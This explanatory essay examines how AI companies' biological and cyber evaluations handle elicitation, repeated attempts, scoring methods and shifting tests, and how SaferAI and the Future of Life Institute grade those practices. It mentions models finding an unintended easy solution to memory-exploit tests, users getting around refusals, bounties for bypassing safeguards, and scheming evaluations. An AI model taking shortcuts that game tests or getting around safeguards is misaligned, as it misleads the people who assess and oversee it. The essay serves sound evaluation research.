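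The 5% comes from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that includes tests of whether models can find and exploit memory errors in small programs. The model received a program's source code and had to reply immediately with an input that would trigger the error, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the "buffer overflow" tests, which involve programs that write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

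Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the same tests with a framework of their own called Naptime. It let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Software then checked whether the proposed solution worked. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of repetition:

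| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from reasoning and tools. Repeating the original prompt 20 times produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score from that approach to level off at about 0.50.

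The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Meta's prompt did not say that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts. But better elicitation cannot give a model an ability it lacks. With tools and one attempt, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.04, and Glazunov and Brand thought that small models struggled to use several tools in a row.

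On a harder set of memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts. Part of this gain came from an unintended, much easier solution to many of the problems. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

In the analysis of o1-preview, Righetti points out that a Google security team had raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%. This seems to be the same work the other critic cited, so the two examples should count as one piece of evidence.

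Neither the retest nor Stein-Perlman's essay suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to professional security researchers. Meta's conclusion was probably right at the time, but its test could not support it, since a much more capable model might also have scored badly if it had to answer without reasoning first. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Meta acknowledged the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation in the next version of the benchmark but used the same method.

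OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not repeat this mistake in 2025. All three let their models run commands on a working computer during the capture-the-flag exercises. Any underestimate in their cyber results is probably smaller, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Answer formats, thinking time and refusals

Models sometimes fail tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, the model sometimes found the hidden string in a cyber exercise but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. An automatic marker would have recorded these answers as failures, but US AISI and UK AISI report that the testers looked for them by hand, counted them as correct and rewrote the prompt.

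Question format can also hide progress between models. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Reed and colleagues note that o1 scored 35% on the harder version, about nine points below o3.

Longer thinking helps on some tasks and not on others. Anthropic used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode in all its biological tests. More thinking improved the model's score on only one of the four parts of LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA, and graders of its answers about biological weapons found that thinking often did not help. In the Naptime experiments, by contrast, doubling the number of steps from 16 to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the harder memory tests from 0.60 to 0.76 (before the easy solution was removed). The difference is probably that extra steps let a model try something, see it fail and correct it, while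 a model answering a biology question gets no new information however long it thinks.

Testers also have to decide how to handle refusals. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's biological tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without safety training when one was available, and for the cyber tests it used both that version and the production model. Testing without refusals matters because users sometimes find ways around them, and someone who stole the model's weights could train them away.

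### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of succeeding at a task on one try, and its tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, a measure testers call "pass@10".

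| Chance on one try | 10 tries | 30 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99% |

The formula applies to a single task. It exaggerates the effect of repetition when applied to the average score on a whole test, because a model may solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A model that scores 10% on 50 exercises might solve the same five every time and never the other 45, in which case ten tries would leave its score at 10%. Deep Research solved 29.6% of OpenAI's professional-level exercises on single attempts and 70% with 12 tries at each. If every exercise had been equally hard for it, 12 tries would have given about 98%.

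Counting repeated attempts is most reasonable when a user can tell which attempt worked. US AISI and UK AISI counted them only for tasks where a user can check the result efficiently. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has succeeded, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols would have to try them to find the right one, which could take months. For biology questions, a company can take the model's most common answer, as OpenAI did, or have it produce several answers and select the best, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Taking the most common answer helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If a wrong answer is the most common, further attempts make that answer more likely to be selected.

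### Anthropic's ten attempts and one attempt

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that if a model succeeds 10% of the time, someone could probably get it to succeed much more often. Stein-Perlman quotes this reasoning with approval. On this view, the ten tries roughly account for better elicitation later.

By the time it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic scored some of its tests of AI research and software engineering by the model's average result on a single attempt. (OpenAI also gave its models one attempt on AI research tasks, according to Stein-Perlman.) One test had 42 programming problems that would each take a person more than an hour. Over 20 runs, the model solved an average of 9.65 problems, or 23%, below the pass mark of 50%. If one success in ten attempts had counted as solving a problem, the score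 could have been anywhere from 23% to 93%, depending on whether the model kept solving the same problems or different ones. Anthropic had the data to calculate the ten-attempt score but did not publish it.

On another task, removing near-duplicate entries from a file, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%), below Anthropic's pass mark of 20%. If that was its true success rate, it would have succeeded at least once in ten tries about three-quarters of the time, and so would usually have passed under the earlier rule.

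There is a fair argument for the change to a single attempt. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could reliably do most of a junior engineer's work, and an engineer who gets a task right once in ten tries is not reliable. Stein-Perlman thought the single attempt was probably unreasonable, but acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed and admitted being unable to reconstruct that person's view well.

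### The two scores for Sonnet 3.6

RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research problems from METR, each hard enough to occupy a skilled person for several hours. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the weak solution it started with, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert's solution. Scores above 1 are possible.

Anthropic ran four of the problems and reported an average score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Sonnet 3.6). Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had measured Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same four problems. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic did not mention METR's figure, but wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it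 hoped to reduce. It also ran few trials, with only four on one of the problems.

Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had elicited the model badly, but noted that METR's way of reporting scores was complicated and that the essay had not investigated it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's full technical report on that model family, describes the method. The model gets a total of 32 hours per problem, split, for instance, into 16 runs of two hours or 43 runs of 45 minutes, and its score is an estimate of the best result from that many runs. The reporting method matters because Anthropic instead reported an average across runs, which will nearly always be lower.

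According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of about 0.15 on RE-Bench and later changed it to about 0.72. Google's updated model card gives 0.73 and explains that the company recalculated the figure using METR's method. The card still puts the model's average at roughly 10–30% of expert performance, which fits the lower score. The new scoring method multiplied the result by almost five, apparently with no change to the model, its tools or its prompts. Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6 differ by a factor of 2.4. Scoring alone could account for that gap, so the example is weak evidence that Anthropic's prompts or tools were poor.

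The choice of scoring still matters. On most RE-Bench problems the model can see its own score, so a user could run it many times and keep the best result. For these problems, the best score is a better guide than the average to how useful the model is to that user. Google DeepMind used the average for the one problem where the score is hidden.

Google DeepMind did not change its verdict when the score changed. In the updated card, the company still argued that the model could not substantially speed up AI research because its median performance was poor. In *Gemini 2.5*, it gave a different reason: it had set its alert threshold above human performance because the problems are short and self-contained, which should make them unusually easy for AI. This reason is sensible, but the card did not include it.

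### How far the examples apply to biology and cyber

The RE-Bench scores and Anthropic's ten-attempt rule concern AI research and programming, so they bear on the biological and cyber verdicts only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for the number of attempts, because in cyber tests Anthropic already allowed up to 30, OpenAI allowed up to 12, and Google DeepMind turned out to have allowed a similar number.

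Stein-Perlman complained in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that Google's preview card barely mentioned elicitation. The model had triggered the company's early-warning alert after solving 4 of 12 hard challenges, and Stein-Perlman expected it to do much better with improved tools. The technical report gave some of the missing details. Google DeepMind used a simple program that prompts the model to plan and revise its plans, let it run commands and Python scripts, and counted a challenge as solved if it succeeded at least once in 10 to 50 attempts. The later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and the company still judged it below the threshold.

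According to the report, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts on this set of challenges, while the other Gemini models had 10 to 30. Some of its lead may come from the extra attempts.

Tools are more relevant to biology, where companies have sometimes left them out. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet no search or DNA software for LAB-Bench, although the human experts had used such tools. To test what difference tools make, the American institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and other models a Python environment with several packages for analysing DNA. It also read trial runs to find common errors and adjusted the setup to prevent them.

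The tools significantly improved the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and Claude did slightly better than the experts. They had no clear effect on the cloning questions, where o1-preview had trailed the experts. This is the best evidence that a low score can stay low despite a serious attempt to raise it. US AISI and UK AISI also caution that using a tool badly can lower a model's score.

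The cloning finding is less firm than the sequence finding because it is based on 33 questions rather than 600. The standard error of a score is 8 or 9 percentage points with 33 questions and about 2 with 600, so the institute could easily have missed a 10-point improvement in cloning. The institutes also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to hire people for the same tasks, and they warned that a tester with more time and money might get higher scores.

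### How much effort is enough

Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so a company has to decide when to stop. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends starting from a proper baseline, running a pilot, fixing obvious failures, checking that the model uses its tools correctly, and working through the available prompting techniques. It also recommends that testers tune their methods on separate tasks from those on which they report results, because otherwise the setup may work only on the test. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

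UK AISI also relates the effort put into testing to the people who might misuse the model. Attackers differ in how well they can write prompts, judge the answers and pay for computing power. The biological thresholds concern someone with basic training, who is unlikely to build an elaborate system of cooperating models, so a score from such a system could overstate the help that person would get. But an expert may build and publish a tool months after the model's release, and a novice can then download it. A company that tests only with the methods available at release is predicting that nobody will find much better ones.

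Outsiders can judge that prediction only if they know what the company tried. None of the three spring 2025 reports in the STREAM comparison fully described this. Reed and colleagues suggested that companies might be withholding details that could help attackers or competitors.

Anthropic's choice of tests has since made it harder for outsiders to check its scores by running the same tests. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic listed the hard programming problems and an internal suite under AI research, but not RE-Bench. METR could measure Sonnet 3.6 independently because RE-Bench was METR's own test. Outsiders cannot normally run a company's internal suite, so they would have no score of their own to compare with the company's.

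## Verdicts that stayed the same while scores rose

Between September 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI published biological verdicts for six releases and placed the models below the threshold each time. Over the same period, several scores matched or exceeded those of human experts. Critics object that a verdict that never changes with the scores cannot really depend on them. In their view, either the tests have little influence on the decision, or the company raises the score it would count as dangerous whenever a model reaches it.

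### When a fixed verdict is reasonable

A company can have good reasons to keep the same verdict after a score rises. The model may still be well below the threshold, even after a large improvement. The test may be a poor sign of danger because harmless models also do well on it. Or the company may have other evidence that outweighs the high score, such as the model's failure on a more realistic task.

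Bayes' rule shows how much each reason matters. It multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by the chance that a dangerous model would score this high, divided by the chance that a harmless one would. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous models that score this high | Harmless models that score this high | Chance of danger after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
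| Threshold far off | 0.5% | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Test a poor sign of danger | 10% | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Good test, but other evidence outweighs it | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47%, then 10% |
| None of these | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |

In the third row, the model also fails a realistic task that 10% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would fail, which brings the chance that it is dangerous back to its starting value. In the last row, nothing offsets the high score, so a company that kept its verdict would be ignoring its own test.

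A company can explain an unchanged verdict by saying that its model is still far from the threshold, but this explanation becomes less plausible as scores keep rising. If the next model improves by an equally informative amount, the 4% in the first row becomes 24%, and a third such improvement makes it 72%. Real tests overlap, so each one adds less than this. OpenAI was describing its models as "on the cusp" by February 2025, so two months later it could hardly have argued that o3 was far from the threshold.

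The poor-test explanation has a different drawback. In the second row, a model that failed the test would have had only about a 3% chance of being dangerous, so a failure was still reassuring. A model that passes has a 12% chance, which may be low enough to keep the verdict, but the company no longer has the reassurance of a failed test and needs another source of it.

### OpenAI's record from o1-preview to o3

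The first row below comes from OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covered o1-preview, and the second from the fuller o1 card of that December. The later rows come from the *o3-mini system card* and OpenAI's cards for Deep Research and o3. Scores are for versions with safety training unless marked otherwise. For comparison, human experts averaged 40% on the virology questions and 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, and the median expert scored 42% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

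| Model | Verdict | Virology, single answer | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench | Biological tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Medium | Not used | 81%, multiple choice | 36%, published later with o1 | 7 |
| o1, December 2024 | Medium | 59% | Open-ended from here on; below 42% | 33–34% | 10. New: virology, BioLP-Bench, open-ended tacit knowledge, design of new weapons. Gone: Cloning Scenarios |
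| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium | 53% | 23% | Expert level | The same 10 |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Medium | 55% | 28% | Above expert level | 6. New: WMDP biology. Gone: every test with human experts in it, and two others |
| o3, April 2025 | Below High, under the new framework | 59% | Above 42% for one version without safety training, below it for the rest | Not reported | 4. Gone: BioLP-Bench and WMDP biology |

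OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, published two days after the one for Deep Research, also rated its model "medium".

The clearest rise was on ProtocolQA, where o3 scored higher than the median expert when OpenAI tested a version with internet access and without safety training. Scores on the virology questions fell and then returned to their starting level.

Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the four tests, but on two of them this depends on which experts it is compared with. OpenAI also gave "consensus" scores, presumably what the experts would get if they pooled their answers. These were 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on the tacit knowledge test, and no version of o3 reached either. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a model which falls short of a panel of experts is still below the threshold,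 but it did not give this as its reason.

The December card also included the expert score that Righetti had found missing from the tacit knowledge test. OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 57% and that every model it had tested, including GPT-4o, did better. GPT-4o also scored about 41% on the virology questions, just above the human average. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "low" for biological risk before publishing either comparison, and it left its ratings unchanged afterwards. It evidently did not treat beating a typical expert on these tests as a sign of danger, which supports the view that the tests carried little weight.

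### Tests that changed along the way

Comparing the cards is difficult because OpenAI kept changing the tests. The most important change was to ProtocolQA. On the multiple-choice version, o1-preview had matched the experts. For the o1 card, OpenAI removed the answer options and gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates. On this version, o1-preview scored below the median expert.

This was a sensible change, since a test that models can still fail is more useful than one they have mastered. OpenAI also explained it clearly, and Reed and colleagues singled out the explanation as good practice. But to an outsider, replacing a mastered test looks much like raising the threshold. In both cases a model reaches expert level, the company introduces something harder, and the verdict stays the same. A reader could tell them apart only if OpenAI had said what score on the new test would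 change its verdict.

OpenAI also changed some expert scores. Between the o1 and o3-mini system cards, the experts' consensus score on ProtocolQA fell from 57% to 54%, and on the tacit knowledge test OpenAI replaced the median expert's 57% with the 80th-percentile expert's 63%. The first change makes models look slightly better and the second makes them look worse, so there is no sign that OpenAI was biasing the comparison. It gave no reason for either change alongside the new figures.

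Dropping tests also didn't always help OpenAI's case. Cloning Scenarios was o1-preview's weakest result, so dropping it removed evidence in OpenAI's favour. Dropping BioLP-Bench looks worse, since models had by then passed the expert score, although OpenAI had already said it considered the test contaminated because the questions were public. The expert score was also a low standard. In a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti's 2024 analysis of o1-preview, the test's creator explained that the "experts" were graduate students, for lack of money.

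The same comment points to a deeper problem with swapping one test for another. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench are both supposed to measure laboratory troubleshooting. GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7% on BioLP-Bench. The models were about equal on the first test, but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on the second, and the creator did not know why.

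The most regrettable loss was the tests with human participants, which came closest to measuring uplift. For o3-mini, seven biologists spent a week answering questions about biological threats with the model's help. Four said it sped up their search and gave them information they would not have found online. Of the six biologists who had earlier done the same with o1, only two said it was significantly helpful in providing such information. These groups are far too small to establish a trend, but this was the right question to study, and OpenAI reported no such exercise for Deep Research or o3. Ho and Berg also noticed that the biology section for o3 was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

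### Whether OpenAI moved the line

OpenAI's reasoning changed more than its ratings did. For o1-preview and o1, it relied on the argument that the models "cannot replace" hands-on laboratory skills. In January 2025 the wording became "cannot yet replace". In February OpenAI dropped the argument from its summary and wrote that the models were on the cusp of helping novices.

OpenAI was responding to the evidence, but its scale was too coarse to show this. "Medium" covered everything from a model that helps experts with planning to one that can almost help a novice. When cyber scores jumped, OpenAI did change its rating, from "low" for o3-mini to "medium" for Deep Research within a month.

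The April 2025 framework did change the High threshold in one respect: it no longer counts helping experts to develop new threats. In December 2024, specialists from the contractor Signature Science tested o1 for this ability. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios "medium" and 12 "low", and did not find that the model added much to existing resources.

OpenAI reported no such test for o3, so nobody outside the company can tell whether o3 would have reached "high" under the old rule. The rule change may not have affected the verdict, but OpenAI had stopped reporting this test in February, two months before the new framework made it less relevant.

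### Two models with the same virology score

When OpenAI released o3, it reported that the model scored 59% on 350 single-answer questions from an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test, the same score o1 had received four months earlier. A reader comparing the two system cards would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at practical virology.

SecureBio later tested both models in the harder, select-all format it recommends. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. They suggest that 59% may be close to the highest score achievable in practice in the easier format, in which case a better model could not score much higher.

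Chance could also have hidden some of the improvement. With 350 questions, the standard error of a 59% score is about 2.6 percentage points, so o3 could have been several points better than o1 without this showing in the results. But the harder format exaggerates differences. If every question had five independent statements, scores of 35% and 44% would mean that o1 judged about 81% of statements correctly and o3 about 85%. The improvement was probably real but modest.

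OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 card. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but Reed and colleagues object that it did not warn readers how the format might affect the result. OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious of the result, since o3 had clearly improved on ProtocolQA, which also tests troubleshooting.

It is unclear whether the better format would have changed the verdict, because o1 had already outscored the virologists by 35% to 22% and OpenAI published no pass mark that another nine points might have crossed. But a flat score makes an unchanged verdict look well supported, and here the score was flat at least partly because of the test.

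### LAB-Bench and the comparison with Opus 4

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out a shorter example from Anthropic. Three months after dismissing LAB-Bench as a rule-out test, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models were below the test's pass mark, without mentioning the earlier dismissal.

A test that is too easy to rule out danger in one model is also too easy to do so in the next. Anthropic may have kept LAB-Bench in the report only for continuity, without relying on it. Its treatment of Claude Opus 4 suggests this, because Opus 4 also missed the pass mark and Anthropic still applied the stronger safeguards. If so, readers of the Claude 4 report had no way to know that Anthropic gave little weight to one of the reassuring results for Claude Sonnet 4. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that some choices like this one might be justified, and objected mainly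 that they were not explained.

Anthropic also supported its verdict on Sonnet 4 by repeatedly observing that the model was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic had said that it could not tell whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold, and if Opus 4 was well above, a somewhat weaker model could be above too. The argument would have been good if Anthropic had known that Opus 4 was only just at the threshold. The gap between the models also ranged from wide on one of the long virology tasks to zero on the bioweapons knowledge questions.

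### The verdicts that moved

Two companies did change their biological verdicts in 2025. Anthropic was first, releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May. In the statement that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but did not claim that Opus 4 was dangerous.

Ho and Berg, who judged the decision largely justified, also noted that the earlier Claude 3 Opus had not reached even Anthropic's most conservative pass marks in biology. So over a longer period, Anthropic's verdict did change as its models' scores rose.

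On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a model related to o3 that could research a question over many steps, operate a web browser and run commands. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, with the matching safeguards in place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did this as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* applies the same treatment to the reasoning version of GPT-5, released that August.

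These decisions partly answer the objection, because a company that raised its threshold every time would not have made them. The verdicts could change, and both companies accepted extra work and restrictions that they could have delayed by citing the lack of proof.

The decisions also support the critics in another way. Both companies cited uncertainty rather than a particular score that had crossed a line, and critics had been saying for months that the evidence on earlier models was uncertain too. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July without definitive evidence, so it needed to explain why a lack of such evidence had led to the opposite verdict on o3 in April. ChatGPT Agent's extra tools may be part of the answer. Another possibility is that the safeguards were ready by July, which would have made a precautionary verdict much easier to adopt. OpenAI had said in February that it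 was investing in them.

Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4. OpenAI placed o4-mini below its threshold in April, but Anthropic declined to place Opus 4 below its own in May. The companies used different tests, so they may have had different evidence. But Anthropic's policy included a burden of proof that OpenAI's lacked, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Greenblatt's estimates

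Few critics put a number on the chance that a verdict was wrong. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated about a 35% chance that o3, properly elicited, was above OpenAI's High threshold. Greenblatt thought Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 could plausibly be above their companies' thresholds too. All three models had outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and no test that outsiders could examine ruled the danger out. Greenblatt is not a biologist and said much of this understanding was second-hand.

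With a 35% chance that the model was over the threshold, OpenAI's verdict was still more likely right than wrong, but Anthropic's policy would require much more certainty to count a model as below it. Greenblatt wanted companies to admit this uncertainty openly, ideally with numbers. If they were not ready to deploy the safeguards but thought releasing the model was still worth the risk, he wanted them to say so and explain why.

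Greenblatt repeated the 35% figure for o3 in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and gave an estimate of 25% for the new model. Gpt-oss-120b seemed nearly as capable as o3, but OpenAI had said that it filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and Greenblatt was unsure how well this had worked. Greenblatt expected the release to cause deaths through bioterrorism but tentatively supported it because open models also help safety researchers.

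The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included o3, has since given some reason to lower that model's figure, but it was too small to be conclusive.

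## How SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded the companies

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded whole companies, whereas Greenblatt's 35% estimate was about one verdict on one model. SaferAI graded the companies' written policies, and the institute graded a wide range of safety practices. Grades make it easy to compare companies, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a particular model was below a threshold.

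### What a grade can say about a verdict

A grader starts from a list of good practices, judges how well the company follows each one, and combines the results into a letter or a percentage. A critic of a single report instead checks whether the tests support the company's conclusion. Righetti's argument about o1-preview, for instance, depended on three tests, and anyone who disagreed could say which one Righetti had misjudged.

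A company could therefore earn a high grade for careful testing and still misread a result, while another could publish nothing and earn an F even though its model is harmless. A grade is more informative about how far to trust a company's verdicts in general. In an invented example, 20% of new models are dangerous. A company with good methods misses one dangerous model in ten, a company with poor methods misses six in ten, and neither ever judges a harmless model dangerous. About 2% of the first company's below-threshold verdicts would be wrong, compared with 13% of the second's, so most of the second company's verdicts would still be right.

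### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI graded only the frameworks, not the tests in any system card. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which cover governance and how companies identify, analyse and treat risks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0% on a criterion means that the framework does not mention the principle, and 100% means that the company has carried it out in an exemplary way. A score of 35% therefore does not mean that a company has dealt with 35% of the risk.

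In July 2025 no company scored above "weak" on SaferAI's scale. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than they had in SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024. By December SaferAI had applied the criteria to 12 frameworks. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The paper says the low scores may be natural. That seems fair, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their standards, and the oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023.

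The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) contain two of SaferAI's scoring sheets. The table lists the figures from those sheets alongside SaferAI's overall scores and the institute's own grade for how well each company tested its models. It includes Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because their results show how far the two organizations' grades can differ.

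| July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Identifying risks | 28% | 27% | 17% | 33% | 5% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 26% | 34% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Setting a risk tolerance (part of the row above) | 7% | 16% | 3% | 24% | 57% |
| Future of Life Institute, risk assessment | C+ | C | C- | D | F |

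Meta had the best scores for identifying and analysing risks, but its model card gave no quantitative results for biology or cyber. xAI had by far the best score for risk tolerance, but the institute found no dangerous-capability tests for its flagship model, Grok 3. A company can write a fairly good framework but publish almost no evidence of applying it. Google, by contrast, did some good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contain few solid commitments, according to SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos.

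Risk identification and risk analysis, the parts of the ratings closest to testing, also contributed little to Anthropic's first place. They make up half of the total, and Anthropic came last of the five companies in risk analysis. If the overall scores use the same sheets, Anthropic must have averaged about 43% on the other half, which covers safeguards and governance, compared with 36% for OpenAI and 16% for Google DeepMind.

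### How much risk is acceptable

A risk tolerance states how much risk a company will accept. SaferAI gave separate marks for stating it in words, attaching probabilities to described scenarios, and quantifying both severity and probability. OpenAI scored 50%, 10% and 0% on these criteria, an average of 20%. That average counts for 80% of the risk tolerance score. The other 20% is for the company's process for choosing its tolerance, on which all five companies scored zero, so OpenAI's risk tolerance score was 16%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored zero on both criteria that involve probabilities.

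This gap helps explain why the companies' pass marks were so hard to justify. In another invented example, a company believes the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands is 0.2% without its model, and it will accept 0.5%. It can therefore accept a model that multiplies the risk by up to 2.5. The company would still have to work out how a score on written plans or virology questions relates to that factor, but it would know what the tests were supposed to detect. Without a risk tolerance, it would have no principled way to choose between limits of 2×, 2.8× and 5×. Anthropic may have done some of this reasoning privately, in the threat analysis behind its fivefold figure.

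The companies did better on the remaining 65% of this heading. The published weights imply scores of about 36% for Anthropic, 44% for OpenAI and 46% for Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute describes the heading as turning a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. The companies' frameworks named thresholds and set out a response to each, which would explain the higher scores.

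Using SaferAI's indicators, the reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative and that it was unclear what specific evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint about individual system cards. If a framework doesn't specify what evidence counts, the staff who write a system card must decide, often after seeing the results.

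### How the Future of Life Institute arrived at its grades

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in late 2024 and three more editions by July 2026. For the Summer 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on seven companies between March and June, mostly from public documents. It also sent them a 34-question survey, mainly about whistleblowing, outside testing and the companies' internal use of their models. OpenAI replied, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

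The institute arranged the evidence on its 33 indicators into grading sheets for six domains. The six reviewers included machine-learning professors, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and AI policy specialists. They graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on) and averaged them.

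The domain most relevant to below-threshold verdicts is risk assessment, which has six indicators:

| Indicator | Summer 2025 evidence on the three leading companies |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | All three reported biological and cyber tests |
| Elicitation | Anthropic and OpenAI described tools and numbers of attempts for some tests. The institute found no such details from Google DeepMind |
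| Uplift trials | One by Anthropic |
| Independent review of the company's own tests | None |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Anthropic and OpenAI named their testers. Google DeepMind did not |
| Bug bounties, or rewards for finding flaws in a model's behaviour | Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a general way around its safeguards. Google's programme excluded such findings, and OpenAI offered researchers early access without announcing any payment |

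Some of this has little to do with whether a model is below a threshold. A bug bounty tests a model's safeguards, and a company could improve its grade by starting one without learning more about what the model can do. The sheets also cover tests of AI research and of scheming, in which a model deceives the people in charge of it. Anthropic's 30 pages on misalignment in Claude 4 presumably helped its grade, but they don't show how much Sonnet 4 knows about virology.

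### The Summer 2025 grades

Anthropic received a C+ for risk assessment, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a scale on which a B meant high confidence that the company would detect dangerous capabilities in time, and a C meant "moderate confidence with concerning gaps."

The reviewers praised Anthropic and OpenAI for testing versions of their models without safety training, and Anthropic for its uplift trial. They also agreed with much of what the other critics had said. One reviewer wrote that the reasoning explicitly linking a test to a risk, with its limitations, was "usually absent". The reviewer wanted companies to explain why and how each test relates to a class of risks, and suggested they learn from the existing literature on risk assessment. Stein-Perlman and Righetti had illustrated the same objection with particular tests. The reviewer's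 version is broader and names no test, so a company cannot answer it by correcting a figure.

One panelist gave Anthropic the highest score of any company but reported "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. On the institute's scale, low confidence corresponds to a D. The panelist may have given Anthropic a D and every other company a lower grade, or may have graded the companies partly against one another, although the institute had asked for absolute standards. The individual grades are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which. If this panelist and others graded comparatively, a C+ overstates the panel's confidence.

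The panel was also concerned that no company had commissioned an independent check of its own tests, and that outside testers had signed non-disclosure agreements.

### Up in December and down again in July

The next two editions covered newer models and more companies. The table shows the reviewers' average scores. The institute did not give these scores for individual domains in 2026.

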